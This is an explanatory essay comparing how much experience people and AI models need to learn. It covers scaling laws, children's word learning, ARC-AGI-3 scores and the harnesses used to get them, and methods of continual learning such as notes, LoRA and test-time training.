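This may matter a lot for driving, because the network that steers has to fit on the car's computer. According to the LessWrong essay, Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, with 16 gigabytes of memory, has room for at most about 32 billion parameters. If driving follows a similar scaling law, some of the billions of miles compensate for the network's small size.

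### Why the formula may fail for a brain

The main reason to doubt the sevenfold limit is that it extends the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it. On Patel's figures, a person has about 500,000 synapses for every token they encounter. The five Chinchilla runs with the least data for their size had at least 2.5 parameters per token. The formula worked badly even for those runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit. Some of the five runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

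Overfitting is one reason a very large network might do worse than the formula predicts. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu trained networks of different sizes on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The best had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones made worse predictions on new images. In their formula, an infinitely large network trained on limited data would do no better than an untrained one.

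Better training can reduce this problem. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that a strong penalty on large parameter values shrank the overfitting term in their formula by about 70%. Kim and colleagues used similar penalties on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person. The loss above its limit then fell almost in proportion to 1/N, with an exponent of 1.02 compared with Chinchilla's 0.34.

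A higher exponent means that models improve faster as they grow, but also that the improvement levels off sooner. By the fitted formula, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on those 200 million tokens has a loss within 0.04 of an infinitely large model's. The estimated fivefold saving in data already assumes unlimited model size.

A different training method might make much better use of a large network, so the reduction in data could be more than sevenfold. But these experiments give no reason to expect that size alone would reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands.

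### Children get better at learning

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say.

In a simple theory of word learning, a child learns a little about a word each time they hear it. If every exposure counts equally, the odds that the child says the word rise in proportion to the child's age. Frank fitted a model in which the odds are proportional to age raised to the power κ, and estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five groups of children. At 10.6, a child who is 10% older has about 2.7 times the odds of saying the word, compared with 1.1 times if every exposure counted equally.

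Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as many as a three-year-old has heard. For these models κ stayed close to 1, so they learned no more about each word from later text than from earlier text.

Some of the children's acceleration may come from better memory and faster processing as the brain matures. Some may come from learning to learn. A child who already knows most of the words in a sentence and can guess what the speaker means needs fewer examples to learn the remaining word.

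The result depends on how Frank compared children with models. Parents reported what children said, so κ also reflects how readily the children talked, while models were measured by the probability they assigned to each word. The models were also small. Marosi and Antal's experiments with chess and Rust show that networks can learn something new from much less data once they have learned related things. Frank's finding is still the most direct evidence that children's learning follows a curve of a different shape, not just a more favourable version of the same curve.

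### Rehearsing, exploring and being taught

People imagine what might happen before they act, and the brain appears to replay recent experience. Programs with world models, such as EfficientZero, use both techniques to learn from far fewer real attempts, so both probably help people too. How much they help depends on how fast the brain can simulate. One commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that most human simulation might be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real life, but Byrnes considers that implausible.

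People also choose what to find out next. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced the planned exploration in their program EMPA with random moves, the program could no longer win many of the games, even though it kept all its assumptions about objects.

A small amount of the right text can likewise make up for a lot of ordinary text. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens with a tiny adjustment to the data. It scored 78.9% on one grammar test of reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%, about the same as guessing. But the researchers knew what the small model needed and supplied it, whereas a child has to notice what is missing or rely on someone else to notice it.

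Hearing more speech may help children learn some things more than others. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on the language that individual children heard. Extra data improved the models' grammar much more than their grasp of meaning or their knowledge of the world.

Teaching saves people a lot of trial and error. Tsividis and colleagues cite evidence that people learn a game faster by watching an experienced player or reading the instructions than by playing alone. But language models learn mostly from things people have written, including textbooks and manuals, so access to other people's knowledge can't by itself explain why models need more text than people do. A teacher's responses to a learner's mistakes may matter more than written explanations, though Frank leaves open how much such interaction speeds up children's learning.

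The order in which children hear things seems to matter less. In the studies that Frank cites, parents didn't usually tailor their language to a child's level, and sorting training text by children's age or by difficulty didn't improve language models. BabyLM entrants who tried curricula also gained little. These results count against the idea that children succeed because adults use simple sentences with them first. They don't test Marblestone's proposal, in which the curriculum comes from changes in the brain's loss functions.

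### Four explanations of the gap

Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation for infinitely large models supports this as long as the training method stays the same, and Frank's results support it more directly. However, a scaling curve describes a particular training method and data set, so people could be on a different curve without being a fundamentally different kind of learner.

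Patel also points to the number of experts that laboratories hire for each additional skill. Laboratories hire as many as they think are worth paying for to make a product that works reliably, and nobody has shown that a model couldn't learn the skill from fewer.

According to the LessWrong essay, most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, model size and methods that researchers already know but rarely use because they take too much compute. The experiments with games support the point about unfair comparisons. The known methods, however, have saved much less data than this explanation requires. The highest limit in the table for the saving from model size is 14-fold, and the best Slowrun result is about 13-fold. The ratios for language start at 28,000, but multiplying these two savings gives less than 200, and even that is too high because they overlap.

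The rest would have to come from the senses, from differences in what people and models learn, and from techniques that nobody has yet applied to language models on a large scale. That is possible, but the essay's author finds it hard to explain why the BabyLM models know so little about the physical and social world, unless sights and sounds would supply that knowledge.

Byrnes expects researchers to discover a much more efficient algorithm that works more like the brain. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card might then be enough to train human-level AI from scratch. He points out that the brain keeps learning, plans with a model of the world and has circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Human brains show that it is physically possible to learn from as little data as a person gets.

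The gap in experience is much weaker evidence that such learning needs little computation, because most known methods of saving data use more compute. Byrnes says his compute estimate rests mainly on how much calculation he thinks the brain does, so the gap is only a small part of his case.

Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the EA Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but infers that general AI is far off because nobody knows how to provide what is missing. This follows only if general AI requires human-like sample efficiency and the missing idea will take a long time to find. Patel's account gives reason to doubt the first assumption, because models have become far more capable without clear progress in sample efficiency. The second is uncertain too. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became central to training leading models within about a year,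 in 2025, so laboratories can adopt a successful idea quickly once someone has it.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Researchers could test most of these claims by giving a general-purpose network roughly the experience of a child, including about 100 million words, years of video and sound, and a real or simulated body to act with. They would train it with existing methods at increasing sizes and amounts of compute, then measure how much practice it needed to learn to drive or to use an unfamiliar programming language.

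If the practice needed fell to human levels, the LessWrong essay's claim that known methods are enough would be right. If it levelled off far above them, Patel and Byrnes would have good evidence that something is missing. The compute needed by whichever method eventually closed the gap would then test Byrnes's more specific prediction. Bouchard's forecast is about timing, so this experiment couldn't confirm it, but an early success would count heavily against it.

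Less expensive tests are already possible. Researchers could repeat Frank's measurement on larger models, and on models with curiosity rewards or world models, to see whether κ ever rises well above 1. They could also give people and models the same games, with scrambled controls and no familiar objects. If people then needed nearly as many actions as the models, most of their advantage would come from what they already knew. If they still learned hundreds of times faster, the difference would more likely come from how they learn.

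## Can current models learn an unfamiliar task from a little practice?

In short puzzle games, the best models now need fewer actions than a typical person. At the start of 2026, the best models could barely play such games. Part of the improvement came from the models and part from the software that controls what a model remembers between moves. It is much less certain that the same models learn as quickly on tasks that last for months and have no clear way to win.

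Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game is meant to be new to both the person and the model, although both already know a great deal. The driving and chess comparisons, by contrast, were between an experienced person and a machine that started with almost nothing.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the shapes are, how they respond or what counts as winning. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

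According to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers allowed players to draw on some basic geometry and physics, and on the knowledge that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players can therefore still use many of the general assumptions that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' experiments, but they can't rely on recognising a key or a ladder.

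Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so players have to use what they have already learned. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

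The Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each and without practice, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The Foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished, and this is what it means when it says that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of those games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

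### How the score works

For each level a model completes, its score is

(h ÷ a)<sup>2</sup>,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it is half as efficient as a person and scores 25%. At 100 actions it would score 4%. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline.

Thinking, rereading notes and running code don't count as actions, so a model can write thousands of words before each move without losing points. Like Chollet's definition of intelligence, the score measures how much experience a learner needs but doesn't measure how much calculation it does.

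Later levels count more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a model that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%. A model that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A model can also make up for a weak level by beating the human baseline on others. The paper's text caps the score for each level at 115%, but its printed formula squares 1.15 and would allow 132%.

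After early testing, the Foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. In at least one game, an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest route, so a lucky player could set a standard that a careful one would miss. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 16, 20 and 30 actions. A model that takes 24 would have scored 25% against the old baseline of 12, and scores 44% against the new one of 16. This change and the higher limit for each level added only about half a percentage point to overall scores, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

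The median includes only people who finished the level, so 100% is harder to reach than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5%. A model could get that score by finishing only the first level of a six-level game, at human speed, in one out of every ten games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models.

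Scores rose quickly from July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Its best scores were 62.7% with one of the two harnesses the Foundation used and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Foundation published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with the more favourable harness. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

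| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many smaller models still score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% on it but 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in evidence it is given but poor at collecting that evidence itself. Some of the difference may come from the harness, though, which ARC Prize doesn't specify in its list of scores.

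### What the harness does

A language model only turns an input into an output, so the harness shows it each new screen, adds whatever it is supposed to remember and passes the model's action to the game. In July, the standard harness worked like this.

1. It gave the model the current screen and told it to win the game by replying with an action.
2. It carried the model's visible reply over to the next turn, so the model could leave notes for itself.
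3. It threw away the private reasoning that the model had written before replying.
4. It dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

One screen has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens. Some levels take a person around 50 actions, so the model could lose sight of the start of a level before reaching its end. It also had to work out from brief notes why it had made its earlier moves.

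OpenAI's staff noticed both problems when they looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. They kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages they used compaction, which condenses the model's history into a summary when it grows too long. OpenAI already used these general settings in its own products. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the Foundation later saw an effect in the same direction when it tested Astra itself.

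Press reports drew comparisons that these scores don't support. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI used the public games, which are easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on those with the standard harness. Many outlets also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the harnesses differed and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

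Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted OpenAI's main point. He told The Decoder that settings are fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, any customer can use them, and testers report both the settings and the cost. The Foundation now publishes scores from two setups. Its Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, while in the standard harness the model must still rely on its visible notes.

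### Was it memory or a better model?

The Foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

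Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because a model that remembers its conclusions has to work out the rules only once, while one that forgets them has to redo much of that work before every move. In cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

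Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort under the standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, this result also suggests that Astra's main difficulty was retaining its conclusions.

Both sets of runs used the same parameters, and the adapter contains no information about the games. So Astra could already work out the rules, and the standard harness hid much of that ability. It probably also hid some ability in the models that scored below 1% in the spring, though nobody can say how much without running them again.

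But memory settings can't explain the whole rise in 2026. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored almost 100% on the harder ones. Scores with the standard harness also rose, partly because newer models seem to take better notes. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where the controls were, how mechanisms had moved and which steps remained.

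The Foundation believes that a truly general AI should be able to win with visible notes alone. That is a reasonable goal, and giving every model the same simple interface makes it easier to compare companies. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

### Harnesses built for the games

General memory settings help with any long task. Other harnesses include strategies that people designed for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well a model learns by itself.

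Researchers at Duke University built software that lets a model search its past observations by writing Python code. The Foundation tested it with Opus 4.6 on games its builders hadn't seen when they designed it. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. The model clearly had no trouble reading the screen or using the controls in the first game, but a strategy that worked there didn't work in the second.

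Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness called Schema.

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program.
3. It runs the program on its past moves to check that the predicted screens match what happened.
4. It plans its next moves inside the program, then corrects the program when the real game does something unexpected.

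This is a world model, like those that learned to play Atari, but it is readable code that the language model writes during play. It also resembles EMPA, though EMPA's designers had to supply the language for the rules.

Schema scored 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 combined. These figures overstate how well the system learns an unfamiliar game on its first try. Whenever Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games in advance, and the Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves.

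The Foundation's competition is a better test of what small systems can do, because entrants don't see the games and their programs run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize (2026) gave its June prize to the company Tufa Labs for a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem. Adding hand-made tools made the system perform worse. By December, Tufa Labs had won the competition with a score of 72.6%.

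*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short bursts of actions. It then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the code it can reuse. When its context fills up, it continues from the files. The model isn't trained on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in its context and its files.

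Frieder credits the result to many choices about design, training and running the model efficiently, not to any single component. One of those choices makes the score weaker evidence of learning from scratch. After six hours, a selected version of the entry switched to parameters that reinforcement learning had improved using earlier attempts by the same kind of agent. So although the entry learned each game's rules during play, it had some preparation in how to learn them.

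Models can't yet be relied on to do this engineering themselves. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models rewrite their harnesses after playing some of the games, then tested the new versions on other games. Of 18 final harnesses that cost less to run than before, only five gained more than five points on the new games. Some revisions improved results on the games used for development but made them worse elsewhere, as also happened when people designed harnesses around a few examples.

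### Did Astra learn faster than people?

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation found that leading models tend either to stay stuck or, once they understand a game, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

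This result is remarkable, given how far behind people the standard reinforcement learning program was in Tsividis and colleagues' experiment. Unlike that program, which started with random parameters, Astra starts with everything it learned in training and reasons about each move.

However, the comparison probably favours the model. The Foundation paid people to attend a 90-minute session and added $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to play quickly and little reason to save actions. A person can press a key in a second to see what happens, whereas a model can spend thousands of tokens deciding whether to press it. A fairer test would pay people for using fewer actions and give them time to think.

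Astra also cost far more than the human players. Its maximum-effort run on the 55 semi-private games cost $17,332, or about $315 a game. The Foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. The price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly, so this difference may not last, but in 2026 Astra used a lot of computation to learn from less experience.

Patel's claim that machines need far more additional experience than people for each new skill no longer holds for the best models on these games. But his claim is mainly about lasting skills, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

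### Getting better by playing again

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player's first encounter with a game. Another way to test learning is to let a model play the same game several times and see whether it improves.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better at a complex board game with practice. In July 2026, none of the tested models did. In a later follow-up, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved, so the July result no longer describes the best models.

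An earlier study, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), let models and eight people gain experience in word-based strategy games. The models improved, but more slowly than the people, and less steadily as their experience built up. Eight people are too few for a precise comparison, and the models are now more than a year old. The weakness is still plausible, because more experience gives a language model a longer record to read, and the useful lessons can get lost among the details unless the model or its harness picks them out.

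Once a model knows the rules of a board game, it has to learn which plans tend to succeed in order to improve, and a single game gives only weak evidence about that. A model can therefore be excellent at working out rules and still gain little from playing a tenth game.

### What the games leave out

The rules in ARC-AGI-3 never vary. If a key moves a block once, it will do so again in the same situation, so one careful test can settle a question. Feedback at work is rarely this clear. A salesperson would need well over a hundred calls to be reasonably sure that a new opening line that works 60% of the time is better than an old one that works 50% of the time. They would still need most of those calls even if they reasoned harder about each one.

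The games also have definite goals. Players aren't told the goal, but the game moves to the next level when they reach it. Someone asked to improve a school or design a product has to decide what would count as success, and other people may disagree. ARC Prize says its closed-ended games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim Astra is a general intelligence. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

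The benchmark also tests learning over only a short time, since most people finish or give up within 20 minutes. Another benchmark, EdgeBench, follows runs of 12 to 72 hours, which is much longer but still only a few working days for a person. An employee uses details they noticed months earlier, which often didn't seem important at the time. A summary written before those details became relevant may have left them out.

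The hardest question to settle is how new the games were to the models. A developer could get a model to generate thousands of similar games, play them and train on the successful attempts. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

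No similar evidence has come out for ARC-AGI-3, and the designers made the private games different from the public ones to guard against training on look-alikes. Such training couldn't have taught Astra the rules of a private game, but it could have taught the model a good routine for any game of this kind, such as trying each key, watching what moves and looking for a pattern to complete. That routine would be a real skill, but the human players started without it. By Chollet's formula, that practice would count as experience and lower the model's score for intelligence.

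Games in other formats offer a partial check. OpenAI points to a recording of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and people had written about the original for years, so the model probably knew a good deal about how to play. A stronger check would be to give models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 an unfamiliar task with no grid, no levels and some randomness, and compare them with people who are also new to it.

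## Can a model retain what it learns after training?

Most deployed models retain what they learn during use only as text in their input or notes, as they do in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Several methods change the model's parameters instead, but they tend either to damage what the model already knew or to lose the details of what it has just learned.

### Why developers fix the parameters

A commercial model serves many users from one set of parameters. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion with Byrnes points out that graphics processors work efficiently only when they run many copies of a model together. The chip can then load each parameter once and use it for everybody in the batch. If every customer had a separately updated model, the provider would have to store and load a full set of parameters for each one, which is two terabytes for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

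Updates can also damage unrelated abilities, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, count a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the costs of every update and say that many organisations can't afford them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a network on new material destroys what it learned earlier. A model with two parameters is enough to show how. Suppose the model predicts café bills by adding its price for a coffee and its price for a cake, which both start at zero.

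1. In task A, every bill is for one coffee and one cake and comes to £6. Training raises both prices equally, to £3 each, and the model is now always right.
2. In task B, every bill is for one coffee and comes to £4. Training raises the coffee price to £4. The cake price stays at £3, because no cake appears in these bills.
3. When the model returns to task A, it predicts £7.

The model could have fitted both tasks, since £4 for a coffee and £2 for a cake would match all the bills. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of bill would have found those prices. Training on task B alone didn't, because the loss no longer measured errors on task A.

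In a large network, each parameter contributes to many abilities, so changing it to teach the model something new can damage many of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. When they adjusted all the parameters, the model's score on a different set of factual questions fell by 89%, whereas a person can learn 1,000 trivia answers without losing most of their general knowledge.

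The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training material with the new. It works, but the amount of old material to replay grows as the model learns more. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original material.

### Keeping the whole history

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the parameters unchanged and keep all past experience in the input. But the computation needed for each new token grows with the length of the input, and every model has a maximum input length. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore shorten long histories automatically.

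*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with other kinds of memory. Agents worked through series of related problems in six fields. In one series, they answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where electronics prices were in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what an agent had learned became wrong.

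To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also ran each system with no memory of earlier problems. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, about the same as the best system's gain.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
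| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes the model keeps itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model keeps itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

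Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. That is too strong for Mem0, which matched the full history on gain but scored lower overall. The test also favors keeping the full history, because each series has only tens of problems. The models tested date from the first half of 2026. Some newer models have improved with practice at a complex board game, so current systems may do better.

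Agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In poker and in studies of disease, experience hardly helped. Compaction can also lose information, and in a study that Tablan and colleagues cite, it lost 60% of the facts in a model's context and some instructions about how the model should behave.

### Writing notes and finding them again

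Written notes take up much less of the input than a full history. Tablan and colleagues tested such notes on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank with about 700 policy documents. The agent tried each task four times. After each conversation, it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search these rules in later conversations.

Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded 1.6 times as often with notes as without them when its only feedback was whether each attempt had worked, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct actions after a failure. Corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

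These gains are real, but the agent repeated the same tasks, so a note written after a correction could contain the answer. The results are better evidence that an agent can reuse the solution to a case it has already seen than that it can handle a new kind of case. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

Storage is practically unlimited, so the difficulty is deciding what to record and finding it later. If an agent apologises to a customer, checks the account and then succeeds, it may record the apology as the reason for its success. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, says that working out which experience caused an improvement is still an unsolved problem. Revising the notes can also do harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model kept merging and rewriting its notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually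 the model did worse than it would have without them.

### Fine-tuning with small added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a grid of parameters W with

W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two together hold about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. A provider can keep one copy of W for everybody, add a different correction for each customer, and remove it to get the original model back.

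The correction can still interfere with old knowledge while it is switched on. In the trivia experiment, LoRA reduced the model's score on other questions by 71%. LoRA can also store less new knowledge than full fine-tuning can.

Lin and colleagues tried to limit the interference by using a layer with a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. For each new fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model learned at least as much as with LoRA, and its score on other questions fell by only 11%.

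A later test was less favourable. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried the method on a model with half a billion parameters. The model's score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its results on two checks for forgetting changed by only about a point. Models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning learned more but also forgot more, so the method hadn't removed the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

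### People and models given the same facts

A fine-tuned model can also learn new sentences without learning what follows from them. Han and McClelland (2025) tested this in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* by teaching people and models an invented chess ranking of five famous Americans.

Learners practised on true-or-false questions about neighbours in the ranking and then saw the correct answers. During practice, the two names in a pair always came in the same order. If Lincoln ranks above Einstein and Einstein above Kennedy, a learner might practise "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and then be tested on "Einstein is better than Lincoln" or on a comparison of Lincoln with Kennedy.

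People needed ten rounds on average to get more than 90% of the practice questions right. Three models with about 70 billion parameters needed 35 rounds when the researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, but only two rounds when the earlier questions and answers stayed in their input.

In the final test, people scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when it put Presley first. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73% respectively. They answered the practised questions perfectly, but did no better than guessing on pairs in reverse order.

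Models with the material in their input did better than fine-tuned ones, but worse than people. They had particular trouble linking separate pairs when the ranking clashed with their expectations. More than half of the people said they had kept the whole ranking in mind, and this group scored about ten points higher than the others. One of the models made almost no mistakes when the researchers gave it the finished ranking as a single line, so it could use a good summary that it hadn't made for itself.

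The comparison makes people look slightly better than they were, because the researchers left out the 18 of 72 participants who hadn't learned the practice questions well enough. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones with more time to reason might well write out the ranking unprompted. Fine-tuning on that written ranking and its consequences might also work much better than fine-tuning on the separate questions. People took the test soon after practising, so the experiment didn't test how well they would remember the ranking months later.

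### Six months at a law firm

Suppose a law firm uses a model to draft documents for six months, and its lawyers correct the drafts. The drafts, emails and corrections come to 20,000 tokens a day, or 2.5 million over 125 working days. In the first week, a partner explains how the firm writes dates. At the start of the fourth month, the firm adopts a different date format. Throughout the six months, one client deletes aggressive phrases without saying why.

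With the full history in its input, the model could infer the client's taste from the deletions, even if nobody has stated a rule. But if the input can hold only a million tokens, it fills up after 50 days. The harness then has to summarise the older material, and the summary might leave out the deletions.

Notes suit the date format well. 300 rules of 50 tokens each would take up only 15,000 tokens, so the model could read all of them before every draft. When the format changes, the model has to replace the old note, or its notes will contain two contradictory rules. It will retain the client's taste only if it detects the pattern and writes it down.

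With LoRA, the firm could train a correction on the edited drafts each month. The model might pick up the client's preferred tone without anyone describing it. But after five months, the training material would contain three months of old dates and two of new ones, so somebody would have to remove the outdated examples. The firm would also need to check that the model hadn't become worse at other work. If the provider replaced the model, the firm would have to train the correction again, but it could give its notes to the new model straight away.

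The firm would probably do best with notes for explicit rules and LoRA for style, if it had enough examples for LoRA. A competent junior lawyer would probably pick up all three conventions without any of these arrangements.

The closest test to this situation, *SCLATE* (2026), covers less than a quarter of the time in question. It ran ten models through 30 simulated working days with different harnesses and memory systems. Every kind of memory was better than none, but adding a separate memory system to the harness's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 combinations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over longer periods.

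### Training while reading

A model can also keep training while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has direct access to only about the last 8,000 tokens and stores earlier material in its parameters.

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each one before it sees it.
2. The program measures the errors and takes one ordinary training step.
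3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the updated parameters.

Only some parameters in the last quarter of the layers change. The researchers added fixed parameters alongside these to protect knowledge from pretraining. They also chose starting parameters that give a low loss after such updates.

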